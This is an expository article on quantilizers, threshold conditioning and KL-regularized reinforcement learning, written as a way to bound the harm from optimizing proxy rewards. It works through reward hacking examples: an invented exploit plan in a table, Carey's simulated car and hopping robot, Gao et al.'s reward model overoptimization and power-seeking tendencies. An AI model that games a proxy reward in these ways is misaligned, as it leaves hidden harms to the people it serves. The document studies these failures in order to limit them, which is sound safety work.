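# Threshold conditioning, exponential reward tilting and quantilizers

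## Base distributions, reward proxies and density ratios

Threshold conditioning, exponential reward tilting, KL-regularized reinforcement learning and quantilization are four ways of steering a generative model or an agent toward outputs that score well while keeping it close to its original behaviour. A generative model is a program that produces outputs at random, some more often than others, such as a language model writing text. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each method starts with the probabilities that a model or a person already gives to the possible outputs, called the base distribution, and shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the base distribution the base policy or reference policy, where a policy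 is a rule that gives each available action a probability.

The score is the proxy reward. It can be a formula written by a designer, the points in a video game, or the output of a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. True utility measures what the designers want and accounts for harms that the proxy omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as U* = U + I, where U* is the true performance, U is the explicit reward that the designer gave the system, and I is an implicit reward that the system never receives. Actions with a high U and a very negative I are the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of a stock-market agent whose task is to win money and whose utility function has no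 term for causing a market crash.

### Why a high score can mislead

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized in 1997. The law implies that a proxy reward may track true utility well on ordinary outputs but badly on outputs that an optimizer picked for their extreme scores.

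Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and pick a score that captures their aim across it. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones, and the aim is a short total commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with better traffic under typical human driving, but that is not evidence about policies no human would follow. When the researchers trained a policy to maximize the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the human-like policy they had started from. They therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and they define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base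 policy achieves. Without the correlation requirement, even the true reward multiplied by −1 would count as a proxy.

Carey's experiments include clearer examples. A simulated car rewarded for its displacement to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over.

The decline can also set in gradually, after a period of real improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized a language model against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they optimized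 by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. Because the gold score came from a model, the results do not capture any further gap between its labels and what people want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the effect occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

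Gao et al. attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the score and the aim are correlated. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths where they are no longer better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the problem may not show up under weak optimization, so tests at that level can tell a designer little about how the system will behave under strong optimization.

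The argument for anchoring is that if the proxy reward is reliable where the base distribution puts most of its probability, then a method that only reweights the base distribution's own outputs, and only by moderate factors, should keep some of that reliability. However, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) concede in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such methods limit the upside of reinforcement learning, since they give up the optimal policies along with the catastrophic ones.

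### A table of four plans

A small invented example makes the quantities concrete. A model writes one of four kinds of plan, and a scoring rule rewards each.

| Plan | Probability under the base distribution | Proxy reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 2 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.0099 | 4 | 0 |
| Exploit of the scoring rule | 0.0001 | 10 | 1,000 |

The cost is the harm that the scoring rule omits. In Carey's notation, I is −1,000 for the exploit and 0 for everything else. The expected cost under the base distribution is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 and the expected reward is about 0.22, so plans drawn from it do slightly more good than harm on average.

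For the ordinary, good and excellent plans, reward and true utility agree exactly. A tester who drew a hundred plans would have about a 99% chance of missing the exploit and concluding that the scoring rule was perfect. But over the whole base distribution, the correlation between reward and true utility is about −0.07, because the exploit's harm of 1,000 outweighs the agreement on all the other plans. *Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate positively with true utility, so this scoring rule would not qualify. The example therefore satisfies the assumption of a small expected cost under the base distribution, but not the assumption of a positive correlation.

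### Measuring the distance from the base distribution

The base distribution gives an output x probability π₀(x), and a method gives it probability π(x). The density ratio is π(x)/π₀(x). If the base distribution writes excellent plans with probability 0.0099 and a method writes them half the time, the method's density ratio on them is 0.5/0.0099 ≈ 50.5. The ratio is below 1 for outputs that the method makes less likely.

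Two summaries of the density ratio matter for what follows. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the method's own outputs:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₓ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Max divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio:

D∞(π‖π₀) = maxₓ ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat both as members of one family, the Rényi divergences, which a number called the order indexes. KL divergence has order 1 and max divergence has order infinity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit equals about 0.69 nats. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so KL divergence can never exceed max divergence.

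The KL divergence can be far smaller than the max divergence. Suppose a method writes the exploit once in 100 draws, compared with once in 10,000 for the base distribution, and shrinks the other three probabilities in proportion. The density ratio on the exploit is 100, so the max divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, because 99 draws in 100 come from plans whose probabilities have hardly changed. Yet the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 10. A limit of 0.04 nats on KL divergence would allow this method, while a limit of 1 nat on max divergence would rule it out. The quantilizer's safety guarantee comes from limiting the largest ratio. Laidlaw et al. prefer a third measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², which penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), which is 0.68 nats in this example.

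KL divergence can still be a strong constraint. Cohen and colleagues observe that it becomes large when a method often does something that the base distribution almost never does, even if simpler measures of distance stay small. A method that wrote the exploit half the time would have a KL divergence of about 3.9 nats from the base distribution. If the method gives a positive probability to an output that has probability zero under the base distribution, both divergences are infinite. The order of the arguments also matters, because KL(π‖π₀) averages over what the method does, while KL(π₀‖π) averages over what the base distribution does, and the two can differ enormously.

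In most applications x is a long sequence, such as a whole text or an agent's course of action, and its density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. If ten successive choices are each twice as likely as under the base distribution, the ratio for the sequence is 1,024. The KL divergence for the sequence is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of only about 10 nats. They add that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and raise the divergence only slightly.

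### What the four methods do to the table

A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility, which here is the proxy reward. With q = 0.01, it keeps only the excellent plan and the exploit, and samples the exploit once in a hundred draws. Threshold conditioning samples from the base distribution given that the outcome scores at least τ. With τ = 4, it discards the ordinary and good plans and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Exponential tilting multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 1, it multiplies the excellent plan's weight by about 55 and the exploit's by about 22,000. KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base distribution. A policy that reached the exact maximum would reweight the table's outcomes just as exponential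 tilting does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out this result.

All four methods raise the expected reward, and none can produce a plan that has zero probability under the base distribution. The first question is whether they are the same kind of bounded optimization, with q, τ and β as different names for one parameter. This matters because the quantilizer has a proven limit on expected cost, and the methods commonly used for language models would be safer if they shared it.

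### Trusted distributions and learned bases

The base distribution and its expected cost are stipulated in the table, but in practice somebody has to obtain both. A trusted distribution is a real source of behaviour, such as careful humans, known to cause little harm in expectation. Carey makes this condition precise by calling demonstrations k-adequate if the expected implicit reward of an action drawn from them is at least −k. The base distribution in the table is k-adequate for k = 0.1. A trusted distribution can still contain a few terrible actions, provided they are rare enough to keep the expected harm low. Trust can also be limited to particular outcomes. Cohen et al. suggest randomly sampled humans as a trusted policy and require only that it avoid the specific bad outcomes at issue. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such distributions come from and how to estimate their expected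 error.

Engineers train a model to imitate a record of what people did, because they have no list of probabilities for everything a person might do. This model, called a learned base, replaces the trusted distribution as the base distribution. In Carey's car experiment, the trusted distribution was the experimenter's own way of playing, known only through 901 manual playthroughs, and the imitator was a small neural network trained on them. The language models that Gao and his co-authors optimized also began as imitators, trained on human-written demonstrations. Cohen and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models of the time were reinforcement learners regularized toward a purely predictive base policy of this kind.

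A learned base distribution can give a plan a different probability than the humans it imitates would. If the table described careful humans, the expected cost of 0.1 would be theirs, and a model trained on their plans might have a higher or lower one. Any guarantee that multiplies the base distribution's expected cost must therefore be stated in terms of either the humans' cost or the model's. Even if the four methods turn out to bound harm in the same way, we still need to determine whether the bound holds when the base distribution is a learned model of trusted behaviour.

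## Quantilizers and their cost guarantee

Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers appeared in 2016 at the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the proposal as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough instead of the best one. A known weakness of satisficing is that an agent could meet its standard by building a maximizer and letting it decide. A quantilizer chooses at random among the actions that meet the standard, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution, so it rarely builds a maximizer if doing so is rare under that distribution.

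Let π₀(a) be the base probability of action a, and let U(a, W) be the utility of taking it when the world is in state W. The agent does not know W, so it ranks actions by expected utility, the average of U(a, W) over its beliefs about W. It then works down the ranking until the actions it has collected have a total base probability of q. It samples from those and ignores the rest:

- Above the cutoff, Q(a) = π₀(a)/q.
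- At the cutoff, the action gets whatever probability is left over.
- Below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0.

The cost guarantee holds under either of two rules for actions that tie at the cutoff. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, while Carey orders them arbitrarily.

In the four-plan table, the exploit and the excellent plans together have a base probability of 0.01. With q = 0.05, that leaves 0.04 for the good plans. Dividing by 0.05 gives the quantilizer's probabilities, which are 0.002 for the exploit, 0.198 for an excellent plan and 0.8 for a good plan. With q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero base probability.

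A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so it places a sure gain of 2 above a 1% chance of gaining 100. Threshold conditioning depends instead on the outcome that actually occurs, so the two methods can differ when outcomes are uncertain.

### Proof of the guarantee

The proof starts from the density ratio. A quantilizer gives every action above the cutoff exactly 1/q times its base probability, gives an action at the cutoff no more than that, and gives the others nothing. So Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. Now take any cost function c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

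Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ π₀(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. The designer does not need to know c, or even to have thought of the harm it measures. But c must be nonnegative everywhere, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

The converse also holds. If a policy π gives some action a* more than 1/q times its base probability, it violates the cost limit for the cost function that equals 1/π₀(a*) at a* and zero elsewhere. The base distribution has an expected cost of exactly 1, while the expected cost of π is its density ratio at a*, which is above 1/q. A policy therefore satisfies the cost limit for every non-negative cost function exactly when its density ratio never exceeds 1/q. In terms of max divergence, the condition is D∞(π‖π₀) ≤ ln(1/q).

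The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy under this cap. Each action can receive probability at most π₀(a)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If a policy gives probability to one action while a better one is below its cap, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility. No such move is left once the best actions are all at their caps and the remaining probability is on actions at the cutoff, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability. Carey, who restates and proves Taylor's theorems, adds that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action with base probability zero, because that action could have an unlimited hidden cost without affecting the base distribution's average cost.

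In the table, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the expected cost from 0.1 to 10, the full factor of 100 that the guarantee allows. The increase is this large because all of the hidden cost comes from the exploit, which is above the cutoff. If the same cost came from a rare plan below the cutoff, the quantilizer would never incur it. The guarantee has to cover both cases because it applies regardless of which plans are harmful.

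This also explains why a quantilizer randomizes. An agent that always took one particular action from the 99th percentile could have an enormous density ratio on that action, 1/π₀(a), despite looking moderate. Carey makes the same point about algorithms that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to demonstrations. Suppose such an algorithm added the natural logarithm of the base probability to the proxy reward in the table. The exploit would score 10 − 9.2 = 0.8, the ordinary plan would score about −0.1, and the other two would score lower. The algorithm would therefore write the exploit every time, at a cost of 1,000.

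Cutting off the very top of the ranking as well would exclude the exploit, but this relies on knowing that harm is concentrated there, which the guarantee does not assume. If any action could be harmful, trimming the top would discard the highest-scoring actions and raise the density ratio on those that remain. A designer who knows enough about how the errors in the score are distributed does not even need to randomize, and can calculate the best percentile and always choose an action there. However, small mistakes about those distributions can greatly change the calculated percentile.

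### A worst-case bound on true utility

Taylor also derived the quantilizer from a question about Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy reward U estimates true utility V, and the designer knows only that the average of |U − V| under the base distribution is at most k. Which policy has the highest guaranteed true utility?

Imagine an adversary who chooses V within this limit. The adversary gains nothing by setting V above U anywhere, since that would use up part of the permitted error and help the agent. The shortfall U − V is therefore a non-negative cost with a base average of at most k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of it on the action with the largest density ratio, as in the converse proof above. The policy's guaranteed true utility is then

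E[U] − k · exp(D∞(π‖π₀))

where the exponential turns the max divergence back into the largest density ratio. For any given limit on that ratio, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward, so the best policy overall is a quantilizer with some value of q. In Taylor's version the agent may also decline to act, and it should do so if even the best quantilizer has a negative guarantee.

In the running example, k is 0.1.

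| q | Expected proxy reward | Expected cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.21 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 2.41 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 4.06 | 10 | −5.94 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

The last column equals the guaranteed value in every row because the table already puts the hidden cost where an adversary would put it. The best choice is q = 0.1, which gives ten times the true utility of the base distribution. Below about q = 0.04, the quantilizer does more harm than good. At q = 0.01, the guarantee still holds, but the designer is much worse off than with plain imitation. The guarantee only limits expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's, so a policy that meets it is worth using only if the extra reward exceeds the extra cost.

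The right q depends heavily on k, the base distribution's hidden cost. If the exploit cost 100 instead of 1,000, k would be 0.01 and the best choice would be q = 0.01, with a guaranteed true utility of 3.06. If it cost 10,000, k would be 1 and no quantilizer would have a positive guarantee, so the agent should do nothing. Because the reward omits the hidden cost, a designer could misjudge k by a factor of ten and choose a badly wrong q.

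*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* treats quantilization as a special case of planning for the worst member of a set of possible utility functions. The post's author does not know which set would make an agent choose actions with probabilities proportional to an exponential of their utility, as in exponential tilting.

### Selection in bits, and the short-output objection

A quantilizer is a bounded optimizer in that q limits how selective it can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures selection by the probability that a random draw would do at least as well, converted to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has achieved log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. Sampling from the top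 fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01, compared with 13.3 bits for always writing the exploit.

The number of bits does not by itself limit cost. Suppose an agent always chooses one plan that has a base probability of one in a billion. If one in a hundred draws from the base distribution does at least as well, the agent has achieved only 6.6 bits. But its density ratio on that plan is a billion, so it could raise expected cost by a factor of up to a billion. A quantilizer avoids this by sampling from the whole top fraction q of the base distribution, which keeps its largest density ratio at 1/q.

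One critic has argued that a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a short output. The claim is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. The argument has two halves:

- Take a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. One of the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and its position in the list takes only slightly more than n bits to write down. A short-output optimizer can name that entry, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer.
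- If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy makes up at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of it, for some constant c. A quantilizer with that value of q therefore does at least as well as the short-output optimizer.

The critic concluded that quantilizers fail, since researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

The objection is right for some base distributions. Suppose an agent can send any of 128 messages, the base distribution is uniform, and the top-scoring message causes a catastrophe of size H. An optimizer sends that message, and so does a quantilizer with q = 1/128. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because the base distribution's expected cost is H/128, and 128 times that is H.

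When the base distribution is careful humans, the second half of the argument applies only if they happen to favour strategies with short descriptions. If the optimizer's options come from these humans, the first half also limits its expected cost. An optimizer that takes the best of N plans drawn at random from the humans can write a given plan only if that plan is among the N draws, which happens with at most N times the plan's base probability. Its expected cost is therefore at most N times theirs. The equivalence shows that a small number of bits is no protection when the options themselves are dangerous, but it doesn't show that choosing among 128 human plans is as risky as choosing among 128 arbitrary programs.

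The same dependence on the base distribution appears in work on power-seeking, the tendency of agents to gain resources and avoid shutdown because this helps with many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that the tendency is not unique to maximizers and arises in many decision rules that designers could direct toward different goals. It formally treats a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. MIRI expected quantilizers to be less likely to seize resources, but only if the base distribution makes such policies very unusual. A uniform distribution makes no policy more unusual than another, so the two claims do not conflict.

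### Repeated decisions

The guarantee covers only one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of many choices, its overall behavior can differ from the base distribution much more than any single choice does.

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two independent games. In each, it chooses a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as utility, and the base distribution is uniform. Let q = 1/8. If the agent quantilizes the two choices together, it samples uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, a triangle covering 1/8 of the square of possible pairs. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1, and these pairs cover only 1/64 of the square. Suppose all of the hidden cost falls on pairs in that small corner. Quantilizing the games separately then multiplies the expected cost by 64, while quantilizing them together multiplies it by 8. The average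 total utility is 1.875 when the games are quantilized separately and about 1.67 when they are quantilized together.

Over T separate decisions, the factor can grow to (1/q)ᵀ. To keep it at 100 over 1,000 decisions with the same ratio for each, the agent could raise no action's probability by more than about 0.5% at each step, which would be close to pure imitation. Quantilizing the whole sequence is more useful because the agent can make larger changes at the few decisions where they help most, but it must then rank entire courses of action in advance.

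Separate quantilization would be acceptable if the cost of a pair of choices were the sum of their individual costs, because each term, and therefore the total, would grow by a factor of at most 1/q. Taylor gave a case in which this assumption fails badly. A trading agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. An agent whose trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI never takes an action at more than twice its base probability, so under the additive assumption it could be at most twice as costly as random trading. But the density ratio for the whole sequence is 2 to the millionth power. Taylor noted that separate quantilization would not produce this sequence, but a cost limit based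 on additivity would permit an agent that did.

Vanessa Kosoy carried the additive assumption over to Markov decision processes in 2018. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves from state to state, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward R. Kosoy assumed that the hidden cost is likewise a sum of unknown penalties attached to the states. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with time discounting included, and let Z_σ(s) be the same share for the base policy σ. The policy that Kosoy calls quantilal maximizes

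E[R] − η · exp(D∞(Z_π‖Z_σ))

where the expectation of R uses the shares Z_π, and η limits the base policy's expected penalty. This is Taylor's worst-case bound with η in place of k and shares of time in place of action probabilities. If the agent could choose any shares it liked, the solution would again be to sample from a top fraction. Usually it cannot, because reaching one state means passing through others, so the simple picture of a top fraction is lost.

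With geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, as with ordinary optimal policies. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize. Kosoy also showed that an algorithm can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing a known process is not fundamentally harder than optimizing it. The trading example still shows the limit of the approach, because Kosoy's penalties can account for the dangerous file only if the state includes the file's contents, and a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents.

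### When ordinary actions are not safe

All of this assumes that the expected cost under the base distribution is low. Taylor pointed out that this might not be true of ordinary human actions, because most of them might turn out either very good or very bad through long chains of consequences. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The average effect is zero, but the guarantee applies only to harms, and their expected cost is 500. With q = 0.01, the guarantee limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 50,000, which is no help when no action can do more than 1,000 units of harm. Worse, if the proxy reward happens to favour the harmful half, the quantilizer will tend to pick harmful actions without the beneficial ones that had balanced them.

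Carey works out what happens when hidden benefits are possible but limited. If the hidden reward of an action is never more than c, and its base average is at least −k, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.1, c = 1 and q = 0.01, the possible hidden loss rises from 10 to 109, because small benefits spread over ordinary behaviour can mask a much larger but rare harm in the base average. If every plan in the table except the exploit has a hidden benefit of 1, the exploit's hidden cost can be as high as 10,999 while the base average stays at −0.1. The quantilizer selects the exploit once in a hundred draws on average, so its average loss is 109 after counting the hidden benefits of the excellent plans.

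Carey finds that quantilization no longer has the best guarantee outside this case. If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden harms do, no policy can guarantee more than the better of taking the top-scoring action and imitating the demonstrations. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where the proxy reward may overstate an action's value but does not understate it by much. Some fairly common actions must also score well above the average, since otherwise the reward gained by lowering q will not outweigh the extra cost.

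Carey's experimental results only partly match the theory. In all three simulated tasks, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and the pinball game. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden reward could be positive in the other two tasks. The tests were small, with five random seeds, and the quantilizers were networks trained on demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem. The results support anchoring to human behaviour more than they support choosing a small q.

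*Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For moderate q, an engineer can draw many actions from the base distribution, score them and sample from the best. Finding one action in the top fraction q takes on the order of 1/q draws, so this method becomes impractical when q is tiny, and the agent would have to search for actions instead. Training a network to quantilize is also difficult because the objective refers to every possible cost function, and nobody can compute the worst of them.

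Paul Christiano suggested considering only cost functions that a learning algorithm can represent and compute efficiently. One network would learn a cost function that is low on the base distribution's actions and high on the agent's, while the agent learned to earn reward without incurring that cost. This resembles existing methods for learning from demonstrations, and engineers could test it. In a related scheme, a second system bets at fixed odds on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution, which removes the need to learn a cost function. The first scheme gives a narrower guarantee, because the proof above relies on a cost function that picks out a single action, and a learned network may be unable to represent one. In the trading example, the network would have to recognize a dangerous program in a million purchases and sales before anyone had run it.

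## Conditioning on an outcome above a threshold

Let S, or success, be the event that an output's score reaches τ. Threshold conditioning samples from the base distribution given S, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of each output x:

π(x) = π₀(x) · P(S | x) / P(S)

Here P(S | x) is the chance that x succeeds, and P(S) is the average of that chance over the base distribution. If the score is a fixed function of the output, as in the four-plan table, P(S | x) is 1 for every output that scores at least τ and 0 for every other. P(S) is then the base probability of passing. Calling it q gives:

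- π(x) = π₀(x)/q if x scores at least τ.
- π(x) = 0 otherwise.

A q-quantilizer assigns exactly these probabilities, because the outputs that pass the threshold are the top fraction q of the base distribution. Threshold conditioning on a deterministic score is therefore the same as quantilization, and its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

If outputs from the base distribution π₀ pass with probability q, the conditioned policy π gives each passing output 1/q times its base density. The KL divergence and the max divergence of π from π₀ therefore both equal ln(1/q). No policy that always passes can have a smaller KL divergence from π₀, because any such policy ρ satisfies KL(ρ‖π₀) = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/q), and KL(ρ‖π) is never negative.

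The converse fails when a quantilizer's cutoff falls inside a group of tied outputs. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer in the table keeps only part of the good plans' probability, which no threshold can do. Its KL divergence is about 2.35 nats, below ln 20 ≈ 3.00, because it multiplies the probability of the good plans by only 8.9.

### Fixing τ or fixing q

A designer can set either the standard of performance, by fixing τ, or the factor 1/q, by fixing q. The base distribution then determines the other. This choice makes a large difference in the running example.

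| τ | q | Probability of the exploit | Expected cost | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.2 |

Raising τ from 4 to 5 leaves only the exploit and multiplies the expected cost by 100. The guarantee still holds at τ = 5, but 1/q is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to offer any protection. At τ = 11 nothing passes the threshold and the formula divides zero by zero, whereas a quantilizer is defined for every q.

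A fixed threshold is also sensitive to changes in the base distribution. Suppose ordinary plans replace nine-tenths of the excellent ones, while the exploit's probability stays the same. With τ = 4, q falls to 0.00109, the exploit makes up 9% of the output, and the expected cost rises from 10 to about 92. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 replaces the missing excellent plans with good ones, so its expected cost stays at 10.

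Top-% behaviour cloning, an established method of learning from recorded behaviour, sorts trajectories (complete runs of states, actions and rewards) by their total reward, keeps a fixed top fraction and trains a network to imitate it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compare it with policies that take the desired total reward as an input. They find the two quite similar when the aim is a high reward, although cloning the top fraction discards the rest of the data. Both methods select by the reward a trajectory actually earned, which can be due to luck.

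### When success depends on luck

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, P(S | a) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and conditioning weights each action by π₀(a) · P(S | a). The size of a failure does not affect this weight.

Suppose the base distribution chooses equally often between two actions. A always gives a reward of 5. B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so its mean is −8. Only B can give a reward of at least 8, so an agent conditioned on that threshold always picks B and gets −10 nine times in ten. A quantilizer ranks the actions by mean reward, so with any q up to 0.5 it always picks A. Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the conditioned agent's mean reward to about 3.8. The base distribution picks B and meets this threshold with probability 0.05, against 0.5 for A, so the agent picks B only one time in eleven. An agent that cloned the top 5% of trajectories would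 again always pick B, since all of those trajectories are ones where B gave 10.

Conditioning on a payoff of at least 8 is still equivalent to quantilization if an outcome means an action together with the luck that follows, because it keeps exactly the top 5% of outcomes. But the agent controls only the action. When it acts, the luck is drawn again from the original odds and is bad nine times in ten.

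Conditioning on a lucky outcome can make an agent useless, but the 1/q limit on harm still holds for a single action. P(S | a) is at most 1, so the density ratio P(S | a)/P(S) is at most 1/q. In the example, q is 0.05, so the cap is 20, and B's ratio is 2. The base distribution loses 10 in 45% of draws and the conditioned agent loses 10 in 90%, which is well within the guarantee. The KL divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, compared with ln 20 ≈ 3.00 if success were deterministic.

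Researchers have studied this problem mainly in return-conditioned policies. An engineer trains a network to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return (the total reward that followed), then gives it a high return as input to choose actions. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a case with three actions that the recorded policy chose equally often. One always has a return of 1, and the other two are gambles with low average returns. Among the episodes with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds took the certain action and one-third took a gamble with a mean of −2.5. A policy that imitates those episodes has an average return of −0.17, and more data will not help, because the episodes really do contain that mixture.

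Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far such a policy can fall short of its target. Let α be the base probability of the target return, H the number of steps, and ε the largest chance that any step departs from its usual result. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the shortfall is at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

The factor 1/α has the same role as 1/q, so even a little luck has a large effect when the target is rare. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.01 and H = 10, the limit is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return of 10, so it rules nothing out.

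They also describe a case in which no choice of target gives the best policy. A good action succeeds 99% of the time but has a probability of only 1% under the base distribution. The usual action succeeds 1% of the time. Conditioning on success makes the two equally likely, so the agent succeeds half the time, compared with 99% if it always took the good action. Most of this shortfall comes from staying near the base distribution, not from luck. The base probability of success is 0.0198, and a quantilizer with that value of q does only slightly better, succeeding 50.5% of the time. In the choice between A and B, by contrast, a quantilizer avoids the loss completely.

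Many return-conditioned policies are conditioned on an exact return, which weakens the 1/q cap. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as the base policy multiplied by a ratio of probability densities for the target return. If returns are continuously distributed, any exact value has probability zero, so 1/q sets no limit. Suppose an action with a base probability of one in a million always returns exactly 7.3, while the returns of all other actions are continuously distributed. Conditioning on exactly 7.3 selects the rare action every time, even if half of the other actions return more. Conditioning on at least 7.3 would roughly double its probability.

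Paster and colleagues proved that a conditioned policy reliably reaches its goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about the environment's random events. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into clusters that do not improve a second network's predictions of those events. It then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster, and the policy conditions on that average. In the choice between A and B, each action would form its own cluster, with averages of 5 for A and −8 for B. A policy given a target of 5 would always choose A. Conditioning on expected return therefore restores the quantilizer's ranking of actions.

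In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Giving the Decision Transformer twenty times as much data did not improve its results. Paster and colleagues report conflicting Connect Four scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. ESPER's score is close to 1 in both places.

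### Conditioning again at each step

An agent that takes many actions can condition on success, S, before each one. It multiplies the base probability of action a by P(S | h, a)/P(S | h), where h is the history so far.

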